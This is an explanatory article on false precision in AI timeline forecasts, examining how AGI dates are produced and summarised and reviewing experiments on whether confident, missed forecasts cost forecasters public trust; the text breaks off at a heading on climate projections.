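# False precision in AI timeline forecasts and public trust

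## What an AI timeline forecast says, and when it is falsely precise

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, or of how likely it is to have reached it by a given date. The most discussed milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters differ in their exact definitions of AGI, and the differences matter a great deal. Other forecasts are about narrower events, such as when AI will be able to take over computer programming from people.

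AGI forecasts differ by decades. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away (Hunt, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, 2026). A few months earlier, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) forecast 2050, using its own definition of AGI and assuming that AGI arrives this century.

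Most people see only a year in a headline, not the details behind it. A year is easy to remember and to hold against someone, so the public may stop trusting forecasters whose dates turn out wrong. This worry is plausible, but it combines several claims, some of which are much less well supported than others.

### Who makes the forecasts

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how its forecasts are produced. For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents are given the years and asked for probabilities, and the other half are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for years. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and merge the curves into one, which respondents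 never see. The answers also depend on the form of the question. When asked how likely it was that a retail salesperson's job could be automated by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Among those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, polls AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month, along with "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records of predicting events) and members of the public.

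Other forecasters build quantitative models. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, predicts when what it calls the Automated Coder will arrive, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The simplest model in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has three inputs and is easy to run by hand. It subtracts one from the factor by which AI currently speeds up programmers, then assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the milestone speed-up minus one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group's scenario work, chose a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a milestone speed-up of 20x. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this gives a forecast of spring 2028.

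Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound on the present speed-up. If the calculation starts there instead, the part above 1x has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes nearly nine doublings, and the milestone slips to the spring of 2030. Both calculations give a particular month, but that precision comes from the arithmetic and doesn't show how well anyone knows the inputs.

According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, most conventionally famous people in AI give no specific predictions, and those who do seldom update them. Hassabis did update his. In October 2026 he gave two to three years, after earlier giving three to five.

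### What a full forecast contains

A complete forecast needs a milestone clear enough that people could later agree whether it happened. It also needs a probability for each date, and some probability that the milestone never happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast comes close to the ideal. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast whether and when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median forecast gave a 25% chance that it will be by the end of 2039, 50% by the end of 2050 and 75% by the end of 2065.

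Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster carefully defines a milestone, then divides a probability of 100% among the years that follow.

| Year | Chance it arrives in that period | Chance it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 17% |
| 2029 | 15% | 32% |
| 2030 | 12% | 44% |
| 2031 | 9% | 53% |
| 2032 | 7% | 60% |
| 2033 | 6% | 66% |
| 2034 | 5% | 71% |
| 2035 | 4% | 75% |
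| 2036–2040 | 10% | 85% |
| 2041–2045 | 5% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | – |

Three different summaries of the table are all accurate. The modal year, the single year with the highest probability, is 2029. The median date, by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, falls in 2031. The interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from 2028 to the end of 2045, and the forecaster gives the milestone an 80% chance of arriving in that period.

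They make very different headlines, though. "Most likely 2029" is an accurate report of this forecast, but the forecaster gives 2029 only a 15% chance and gives a 68% chance that the milestone comes later. So even if every number in the table is as good as it could be, a forecaster publicly known for "2029" will probably see that year pass without the milestone. The chances are more balanced around 2031, with a 44% chance that the milestone comes earlier and a 47% chance that it comes later.

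The mode and median differ because the distribution is skewed. A future milestone cannot arrive before today but can be late by any amount, so the probabilities trail off to the right. Real answers are even more skewed. Adamczewski tabulated how many years researchers expected to pass before there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years.

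A model can also produce a date that looks like a median but isn't. The median comes from running the model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random and taking the middle result. Running it once with every input at its middle value can give a noticeably different date, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out. The group wrote that post partly because newspapers had compared an old modal year, from its scenario *AI 2027*, with newer figures of other kinds. In the invented table, the same mistake would turn 2029 into 2031, a two-year "delay" in the forecast of someone whose views had not changed.

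### What counts as false precision

False precision means stating a forecast more exactly than the evidence allows. A forecast can include an exact year without being falsely precise. For example, "My median is 2031, and I would not be surprised by 2028 or by 2045" is a fair summary of the table, but "AGI in 2031" is not, because it leaves out the uncertainty.

Psychologists study a related error called overprecision, in which forecasters are too certain of their own beliefs. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), distinguish it from two other things called overconfidence, which are overrating one's own performance and wrongly thinking oneself better than others. Researchers test for overprecision by measuring calibration, or how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. When people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer,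 the ranges contain it less than half the time.

Testing a forecaster for overprecision takes many questions, and AGI arrives at most once. A single miss doesn't prove overprecision, because an 80% interval should miss one time in five. False precision is easier to catch, since anyone can compare a published date with the reasoning behind it on the day it appears. A forecaster can have either fault without the other. One with a sensible forecast table commits false precision by telling a journalist "2029", while an overprecise forecaster may sincerely believe the much-too-narrow range they report.

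False precision is also different from inaccuracy. If the milestone does arrive in 2029, the bare forecast "2029" was accurate, but it was still falsely precise because it had a 15% chance and sounded much more likely. Vague forecasts such as "soon" or "in the coming decades" have the opposite problem. They can hardly be wrong, but they are of little use to anyone with a decision to make. Many public statements fall in between, giving a range but no probability. "Two to three years" might be a range that the speaker is 90% sure of, or only the two most likely years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) charts many researchers' forecasts with comparable 80% intervals, but these intervals are guesses because the researchers meant different things by their ranges.

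### Where the excess exactness comes in

False precision can start in the forecaster's own judgment. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) gave 43 people 42 general-knowledge questions with numerical answers and asked for ranges that they were 95% sure of. The true answer fell inside the range 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the best-calibrated person would have had to make the ranges five times wider, and the median person seventeen times wider. Expertise did not obviously help. In an earlier study that they cite, business managers answered questions about their own industries, and the true answer fell inside only 38% to 58% of their 90% ranges. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues suggest that this happens because people know their knowledge is limited but don't know how to spread out their probabilities to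 allow for it.

Trivia questions are very different from technology forecasting, and nobody can work out the equivalent factor for AGI forecasters yet. If the best factor in that experiment applied to them, a sincere five-year range would need to be twenty-five years wide. Some forecasters do correct for overconfidence. One contributor to the AI Futures Project update thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was "too confident" and cut it to 60%. Eli Lifland, also in the group, had earlier put a related milestone in 2030, rather than the model's December 2028, to allow for mistakes the modellers had not thought of.

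A forecast can also seem more exact than it is because of which summary someone chooses to publish. The researcher survey included one question about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another about when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. In the original analysis of the 2023 answers, the 50% point is 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations. Adamczewski found evidence that the press and others had reported the tasks result far more widely. "Experts say 2047" therefore gives an exact year but omits an answer 63 years later to what sounds like almost the same question.

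A median alone also doesn't show how much experts differ. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, which pools the two questions, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but the middle half of experts range from 1% to 60%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, estimate that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. For a one-line summary, Adamczewski would replace the median year with two points, 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

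Even careful publishers can omit a forecast's assumptions. The heading over the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI result gives a median forecast of 2050, but that figure assumes that AGI comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though medians of separate answers need not multiply exactly. Without the assumption, the median would be some years after 2050.

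*Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026), a French news item on the Hassabis interview, reports in its text that AGI *could* appear by 2028, or even 2029. Its headline has Hassabis foreseeing AGI's arrival from 2028, which turns a possibility into a prediction and leaves out 2029. Hunt's headline on the same interview kept the range. Neither account gives a probability.

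The oddest case is an exact year for an undefined milestone, which looks testable but isn't. If nobody has said what counts as AGI, then in 2029 someone who forecast "AGI by 2028" can point to an impressive system, a critic can point to something it does badly, and neither is wrong. The 63-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations suggests how much the wording can matter. Even the Forecasting Research Institute post has a footnote that describes AGI as beating the top human performance on most non-physical work, a higher bar than the 90th-percentile professional in its main text. Narrowing the range of years doesn't help, because no range can express doubt about what would have to happen.

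### Why people give and want exact dates

People who ask for a forecast want it to be both accurate and informative, but these aims conflict. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described this trade-off and tested it by having people rank estimates. In one case, respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. The experimenters told them that the true number was 159, which only the wider range contains, but 90 per cent preferred the narrower one.

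People's choice of the narrow range was reasonable, and they may not have been swayed merely by its precision. The middle of the narrow range is 14 away from the truth, while the middle of the wide range is 16 away. The narrow estimate was therefore the better guess, and it was also more informative.

Yaniv and Foster also proposed a way to score a miss. Take the distance between the truth and the middle of the estimate, and divide by the width of the estimate:

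normalised error = |truth − midpoint| / width

For the UN question, an estimate of 120 to 140 scores about 1.5 and an estimate of 130 to 132 scores about 14, although the two are almost equally far off. The idea is that people judge an error against the precision the speaker claimed. If an AI milestone arrives in 2035, the forecasts "2029" and "2028 to 2033" both miss, but the first, treated as a range one year wide, scores 6 and the second about 0.75. If the public judges forecasters this way, an exact date makes a similar miss look several times worse. This is a conjecture about listeners, and Yaniv and Foster wrote only that people "might" dislike the precise error more.

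They also noticed that the reward for being informative comes sooner than the reward for being accurate, because listeners can tell at once whether a forecast is informative but must wait to learn whether it was accurate. With AI timelines the wait may be years or decades, so forecasters are probably more tempted to give a precise answer than they are when forecasting next week's weather.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how coarse an answer to give, and found that they often gave answers finer than their own confidence supported, especially when they knew little. When "don't know" was available, people could use it to avoid choosing between an uninformative answer and one they weren't confident in. An essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern uses this trade-off between informativeness and confidence to defend people whose ranges are too narrow. They may be trying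 to say something useful, and may be less sure of it than the range suggests. If so, some of what psychologists record as overprecision in people's beliefs is false precision in how they answer.

People also take precision as a sign of confidence. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer showed volunteers other people's answers to geography questions, some to two decimal places (20.85 miles) and some to the nearest mile, and the volunteers judged those who gave more digits to be more confident. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes the follow-up, in which players guessed prices and chose whose suggestions to rely on. They preferred advisers who had suggested prices like $63 to advisers who had suggested $60. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* gives the number of players as 163.

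Reading precision this way has some basis, since Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that more precise estimates tend to be more accurate and that the people who give them tend to be more confident. But Zhang and Schwarz (2013) found that people relied more on fine-grained figures only when they had no reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* even found that people believed health risks more when they were given as whole numbers than with decimals, though the effect was tiny. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review, discusses the "congruence principle" of the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten, by which the exactness of an estimate should match the uncertainty of the outcome. On this view, a speaker who offers a point prediction of something nobody can calculate will seem less credible even before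 anyone knows the outcome. The same review reports that showing confidence backfires once listeners can check the speaker's accuracy.

The economist Charles Manski calls false precision in policy analysis "incredible certitude". *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) criticises analysts who make exact predictions based on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2020) examines why they do it, and the usual answer is that their audience demands it. Manski recalls another economist, Jerry Hausman, objecting in 1988 that a client needs a single number and has no use for a range. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, predicted that a health care bill would cut federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. Its letter acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but did not quantify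 the uncertainty.

Manski doubts the excuse that the public can't cope with uncertainty. He finds the evidence for this weak and thinks people vary in how they handle uncertainty. He also worries that readers will eventually stop taking such scores at face value, and he wants the Office to protect its reputation by publishing a low and a high figure. He reasons that scientists who want people to trust what they know should be open about what they don't know. This is appealing, but he does not test it.

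### The argument that exact dates cost trust

Spelled out, the case against exact AI dates has five premises:

1. AI timeline forecasts reach the public as dates narrower than the evidence allows.
2. Some of those dates prove wrong.
3. The public notices, and blames the forecasters.
4. Trust falls further than it would have fallen if the forecasters had given an interval.
5. Forecasters can give intervals without a greater loss elsewhere.

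The first premise is the easiest to support, at least for summaries and headlines. The second needs care, because a date can be wrong in either direction. A forecast is premature if its date passes before the event happens, and late if the event happens well before its date. Worries about crying wolf concern premature forecasts, but the public would also have grounds for complaint if it had heard "2060" and the event happened in 2030. A forecast of an undefined milestone may never be proved wrong, but only because no one can establish whether the milestone has been reached.

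The third premise confuses trust in a forecast with trust in the forecaster. People can stop believing a number but still trust the person who gave it, as they do with weather forecasters, or they can lose trust in both. Only losing trust in the forecaster would do the damage the argument predicts, and studies measure the two kinds of trust separately.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, that missing an exact date damages trust more than missing an interval. Showing that missed dates damage trust is not enough, because missed intervals may damage it just as much. Normalised error is a reason to expect the exact date to do worse. The UN experiment is a reason to doubt it, because people there saw a precise estimate fail and still preferred it to a vague one that succeeded.

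The same experiment is relevant to the fifth premise. If listeners like narrow answers, a forecaster who gives a wide range may lose attention or influence immediately, for a benefit that may come years later or never. Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out specific hypotheses is valuable even when any one of them is unlikely. A forecaster could therefore accept the first four premises and still reasonably publish the date.

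No known study directly tests whether missing a predicted AI date lowers trust in the forecaster. Most of the evidence for the last three premises has to come from fields where experts have been making public forecasts, some of them wrong, for much longer.

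## Trust in a forecaster, and what a wrong forecast does to it

Trusting a forecaster means relying on what they say about things that are hard to check. People usually trust forecasters they think are competent, honest and well-meaning, but a forecaster may be honest and know very little about AI, or know a lot and give an early date to please investors. A source's credibility is how far it seems worth believing. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark) treats credibility as a combination of trust (the source seems reliable and unbiased) and expertise (the source seems to know the subject).

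A missed AI date could damage trust in the forecaster's competence or in their motives. Listeners may decide that the forecaster knew less than it had seemed, or that the date was really an advertisement. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) distinguishes these two kinds of trust and studies only the first. Most experiments on wrong forecasts also study only trust in competence. Their witnesses, advisers and forecasters have nothing obvious to sell, so the results probably apply better to academic forecasters than to the head of an AI company.

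### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust in a forecaster by asking people about it. Jenkins and colleagues had people rate from 1 to 5 how knowledgeable an expert seemed and how far they trusted the expert to give complete and unbiased information, then averaged the two ratings. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) used six statements, including "I trusted my advisor" and "I liked my advisor".

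Another method is to watch whether people follow the advice. Sah and colleagues had participants make an estimate, hear an adviser's figure and then revise:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |adviser's figure − first estimate|

Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 from an adviser and moves to 160 scores 0.5 for moving halfway to the advice. People who rate an adviser highly do tend to move further, but the correlation between ratings and movement was only 0.44 in one of the team's studies and 0.20 in the other. A survey showing that people trust AI forecasters less would therefore be weak evidence that they had stopped acting on the forecasts, and vice versa.

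The experiments also differ in what people rate. In the adviser experiments they rate the person, which measures trust in the source, while in the weather experiments they mostly rate how much they trust the forecasts, which measures trust in the number. Some of the weather experiments present only temperatures on a screen, with no forecaster, so they can't show whether a bad forecast harms anyone's reputation.

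### Deserved and undeserved losses

A forecaster deserves to lose trust when a wrong forecast exposes overprecision, but not when the forecaster was well calibrated and the outcome was unlikely. An observer who sees only one wrong forecast can't tell these cases apart.

Even so, a reasonable listener should trust a forecaster somewhat less after a miss. Suppose the listener thinks it equally likely that the forecaster is well calibrated, with 80% intervals that contain the truth 80% of the time, or overprecise, with "80%" intervals that contain it only 40% of the time. A miss has a 20% chance if the forecaster is well calibrated and a 60% chance if not. After one miss, the probability that the forecaster is well calibrated falls from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. A well-calibrated forecaster can therefore lose a lot of trust even when the listener reasons correctly.

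How much a miss lowers trust depends heavily on how sure the forecaster sounded. If the forecast was "a 15% chance that it happens in 2029", a miss was always the likely result. Even if events that overprecise forecasters give a 15% chance happen only 5% of the time, the listener's trust falls only from 50% to 47%. But suppose the forecast was just "2029", and the listener heard it as 95% certain. If the listener thinks overprecise forecasters are right 40% of the time when they sound that sure, trust should drop from 50% to about 8%.

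These inputs are invented, but they give a rationale for the argument's fourth premise, that a forecaster loses more trust by missing an exact date than by missing an interval. The premise depends on people taking an exact date as a claim of near-certainty. If they already discount such dates heavily, most of the difference disappears. Whether real people behave at all like this listener is still an open question.

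### Confident and wrong

Errors lower trust. Burgeno cites experiments in which investors ranked accurate financial analysts above inaccurate ones for competence and trust, and in which mammography patients who imagined a false positive reported less trust and said they were more likely to delay their next test. It is harder to say whether the same error lowers trust more when the speaker sounded sure.

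In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested how a mistake affects the credibility of confident and unsure courtroom witnesses. According to *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being unsure, and in half the versions the witness was wrong about when a campus thief had left the victim's room. Students found the confident witness more credible than the unsure one when the testimony contained no mistake, but less credible when it did.

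In a second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. Then they believed the unsure one more, even though the mistake had nothing to do with the accident. If forecasting works the same way, a researcher who misses a confident AI date could lose credibility on other subjects, such as AI safety, even if their claims there never depended on the date. But the samples were small, with about a dozen students for each version of the transcript, and people don't expect a forecaster to know what will happen in 2030 the way jurors expect a witness to know what happened.

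In a 2008 follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between two opposing witnesses, and concluded that credibility depends on whether sources were justified in their beliefs. That is close to the distinction between deserved and undeserved losses of trust. People also seem to learn to judge sources this way. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults found informants less credible when their confidence didn't match their accuracy, while children of five and six did not.

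Sah and colleagues moved the question from testimony to numerical estimates, which are closer to forecasts. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs and could win money for accuracy. Each had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser named a ten-pound band and said how sure they were, averaging 95% for confident advisers and 30% for modest ones. For five photographs in a row the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. The second study, with 377 people, repeated this in one of its conditions. The advisers' credibility ratings, out of 5, were:

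| Adviser | First study | Second study, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Modest and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Modest and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

In the first study, the modest adviser scored 0.83 points lower when wrong than when right, and the confident adviser scored 1.77 points lower, about twice the difference. In the second study, the differences were 1.29 and 2.02. These results are the best experimental support for the fourth premise because they come from numerical estimates whose accuracy people could see.

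The support is weaker than it looks, partly because the confident advisers were extremely overconfident. A well-calibrated adviser who is 95% sure each time would be wrong five times in a row about once in three million tries, while one who is 30% sure would be wrong that often about one time in six. Participants were therefore right to punish the confident advisers, whose errors were proof of overconfidence, while the modest advisers' errors could be ordinary bad luck. Missing one AGI date is much weaker evidence that a forecaster is overconfident.

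The other reason is that people rated the confident adviser lower but took about as much of the advice. They followed wrong advisers less than right ones (a weight of advice of 0.54 against 0.84 in the first study), but how sure the adviser had sounded made no significant difference.

Forecasters may lose no trust for milder overconfidence. Sah and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Price and Stone, in which two advisers predicted whether stocks would rise or fall. The advisers always agreed on the direction, but one stated 15 percentage points more confidence. Participants saw the results of 24 predictions and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that the gap may have been too small for people to notice. Much false precision in AI forecasts could be similarly hard to notice, although replacing an 18-year interval with a single year surely isn't.

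### When nobody checks

These findings apply when people get free, immediate feedback. In Sah and colleagues' second study, some participants got no feedback, and they rated the confident adviser as more credible than the modest one (3.54 against 3.20) and gave the confident adviser's advice more weight (0.93 against 0.60). Accuracy made no difference, because these participants couldn't see it.

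Other participants could buy feedback before each photograph with one of their lottery tickets. Only 44% ever did, including 53% of those with a modest adviser, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. So confidence made advisers more persuasive and also made people less likely to check them. Sah and colleagues remark that the predictions of political candidates and management consultants are often hard to assess because they are vague, conditional and take a long time to resolve.

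The same is true of AI timelines. Until the predicted date arrives, the public has no feedback on the forecast, and naming an exact year probably raises the forecaster's standing. Afterwards the public is in something like the paid condition, because few people will make the effort to find out what someone said in 2023 and what they meant by AGI.

An exact date is at a disadvantage in keeping trust because it is easier to check than a stated confidence level. Anyone can see in January 2030 whether a forecast for 2029 came true, and a journalist can check it for millions of readers at once, whereas scoring "10% by 2028, 90% by 2045" takes some thought and may have to wait until the 2040s. A forecaster who wants to avoid blame could exploit this by giving intervals so wide that they can't fail. Intervals may therefore keep trust better partly because they are harder to check.

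### When the forecaster was only unlucky

Jenkins and colleagues studied experts who, unlike the advisers in the weight-guessing task, may have done nothing wrong. In their first experiment, 291 people recruited online read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist had said that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, or that there was a "20% likelihood" that it would, or had given both the word and the number. Participants rated the expert, learned that the lava had gone that far, and rated the expert again.

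After the event happened, the expert's credibility fell in every group, though a 20% event should happen one time in five. It fell least when the expert had given only the number and most when the expert had given only the word. People also judged the numerical prediction the least incorrect. A second online sample of 300 produced the same result. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so the event seems to contradict the forecast when it occurs, while "20%" leaves both possibilities open.

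The next two experiments, with 243 and 246 people, used a flood and a forest fire and compared "20%" with ranges such as "10–30%" and "15–25%". Credibility fell again, and the ranges did no better or worse than the single figure. This is weaker evidence against the fourth premise than it appears, because these were ranges of probability. The equivalent for AI would be comparing "a 20% chance of AGI by 2030" with "a 10 to 30% chance of AGI by 2030", both of which already express uncertainty. The public argument is about "AGI in 2030" versus "AGI between 2028 and 2045", and Jenkins and colleagues say they are not testing ranges of outcomes. They also cite an experiment by Dieckmann and colleagues on forecasts of a terrorist attack, in which people gave a forecaster more credit and less blame for a range than for a single percentage.

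The finding that numbers protect credibility comes from testing unlikely events that happened, which are like forecasts that were too late. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), by the same researchers, tested the equivalent of a premature forecast, a likely event that fails to happen, and found that the choice between words and numbers made no difference. The finding therefore applies to a forecaster who said "a 10% chance by 2030" and then saw the event happen, but there is no sign that numbers help one who said "70% by 2027" and saw nothing happen.

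In the experiments, no group read about an unlikely event that didn't happen, so it isn't clear how much of the fall in credibility came from the outcome. Format also had no consistent effect on what people did. It didn't change their decisions about evacuating the city, and every group was willing to pay more for home insurance after the disaster. In the third experiment, the expert lost more credibility with people who were worse with numbers. That is worrying for anyone addressing the general public, but most participants were fairly numerate, and the researchers wanted a more varied sample before relying on the result.

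### Many forecasts from the same source

Weather comes closest to being a field where the public sees one source make repeated forecasts and learns how each one turned out. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, had people play the role of a road maintenance manager. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes road-salting experiments of this design in detail. On each of 120 simulated winter days, students saw a forecast of the overnight low and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salt. If they didn't and it froze, they paid a $6,000 penalty. The best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six.

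Some students saw only a temperature. Others also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as "20 out of 100 days like this". Half the forecasts were off by about 3°F on average and the other half by about 6.5°F.

Students who saw the more accurate forecasts first rated their trust at 2.14 out of 5 when they saw only a temperature, 2.58 with the percentage and 2.82 with the frequency. Larger errors lowered trust in all the groups. The probabilities raised trust overall, but LeClerc's analysis found no significant evidence that they reduced the fall in trust when forecasts got worse. This differs from the usual reading, which Burgeno also gives, that stating the uncertainty reduces the damage. The analysis did find that the quality of people's decisions got worse by less when they had the probabilities. Students were rating how far the forecasts helped them decide, so their higher ratings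 may simply reflect more useful information.

This matters for the fourth premise, which is about how far trust falls after a wrong forecast. If the probability group starts with more trust and loses the same amount, stating uncertainty still helps trust, but it doesn't reduce the loss from a wrong forecast. The probabilities in the game were also reliable by design. AGI forecasters can't offer that assurance, because there is no record of AGI forecasts to check against.

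The order in which students saw the forecasts had a large effect. Those who saw the bad forecasts first later rated their trust in the good ones at 2.36, against 2.86 among students who saw the good ones first. Stating a probability also gave no advantage among students who began with bad forecasts. These students still trusted the good forecasts more than the bad ones, which they had rated at 2.02, so some trust returned within a single session. LeClerc's conclusion that lost trust could not be regained is therefore slightly overstated. How much trust would return over ten years of AI forecasts is unknown, but the order effect suggests that a forecaster who starts giving intervals only after a well-known miss will gain less from them than one who gave them earlier.

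### False alarms and missed events

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) adapted the game to test whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. In LeClerc's fuller account, a computer aid recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold set by the experimenters. The threshold ranged from 10%, where 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, to 40%, where 53% were. The analysis covered 354 students over 60 simulated days.

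Trust was only slightly lower when false alarms were more common, at 2.33 out of 6 for the most cautious aid and 2.76 for the least cautious. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% cut false alarms from 64% to 60% but did not significantly change trust, decisions or compliance. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved decisions and compliance, and may have raised trust slightly.

People also followed the least cautious aid less than the two in the middle, although their ratings showed no less trust in it. LeClerc suspects that the missed freezes were to blame. This is plausible, because it froze on 18 of the 60 nights, and the aid with the 40% threshold warned of only 7 of those freezes, while the aid with the 20% threshold warned of 16. Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms but misses more events. AI forecasters face the same tradeoff, and one who never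 predicts a development too early will eventually predict one too late.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings is mixed. LeClerc cites field research in which residents gave past false alarms as a reason for ignoring hurricane evacuation orders, but also an analysis that found most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would do so again. Their false alarm had meant a long drive and a few nights away from home. Most newspaper readers lose nothing when a predicted AI date passes, so they have less reason to resent the forecast or remember it. People who chose a degree or ran down their savings because they expected AGI by 2027 are more like the evacuees, and an average over the whole public could hide their reaction.

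### Changing a forecast before it fails

Forecasters whose date begins to look wrong may be tempted to leave it alone, because revising it looks like an admission of error. Burgeno describes a case from October 2016, when forecasters predicted extraordinary winds in western Washington State. Within days the weather model showed a much lower chance of them, but the forecasters left the public warning unchanged, partly to preserve trust by staying consistent. The storm weakened and moved out to sea, and critics attacked the forecast locally and nationally.

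Burgeno and Joslyn tested the trade-off directly. Participants played a school administrator who saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday of Wednesday's snowfall and had to close the schools if they expected six inches or more. They then learned how much snow fell and rated their trust in the forecasts. The two forecasts either agreed or differed, and the final one was either right or wrong. The first experiment had 363 participants (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2018, poster, *The Impact of Inconsistent Forecasts on Trust*). Two further experiments tightened the controls, for instance by making the changes between forecasts the same size as the errors, and a fourth used real historical forecasts.

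In all four experiments, a wrong forecast reduced trust more than a changed one did. Changing the forecast also had benefits. People who saw it change took this as a sign that the situation was uncertain, expected a wider range of outcomes and were more willing to close the schools. In the last experiment, half the participants also received a reliable probability of heavy snow, which increased these benefits.

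This suggests that an AI forecaster who moves a date from 2027 to 2030 while 2027 is still in the future will lose less trust than one who defends 2027 until it passes. The analogy with weather forecasting is loose, though. Most people know that Tuesday's snow forecast is better than Monday's, but they may not think the same of a researcher's second opinion on AGI. A snow forecast also resolves within days, while an AI forecaster may revise five or six times before anything resolves, and nobody has tested whether the small losses of trust add up. Finally, people don't usually suspect a weather forecaster's motives for changing a forecast, but they might well suspect a company that moves its date closer just before raising money.

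The participants saw single figures for the snow, so the experiments don't show whether revising an interval loses a forecaster less trust than revising a date. It might, because a forecaster whose 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2045 can move the median from 2031 to 2033 and stay well inside the original interval, while one known to the public for "2031" has to retract that date.

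## Climate warnings with dates and trust in climate scientists

Few people who hear a climate projection for 2100 will live to see whether it was right. Climate projections resemble AI timelines in this respect more than weather forecasts do. Scientists have published climate projections for decades, often with dates.

Climate projections also depend on what people do in the meantime. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, projects that the Arctic Ocean will be practically free of ice in September by about the middle of the century if greenhouse gas emissions are intermediate or high, but not if they are low (summarized in Kim, Min and colleagues, 2023, *Observationally-constrained projections of an ice-free Arctic even under a low emission scenario*). If the warning leads governments to cut emissions and the ice survives,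 the projection was still sound, but someone who heard only "ice-free by 2050" will remember a wrong prediction. An AGI forecast that assumes steady growth in spending on computers has the same problem if the spending stops.

### A range that raised trust

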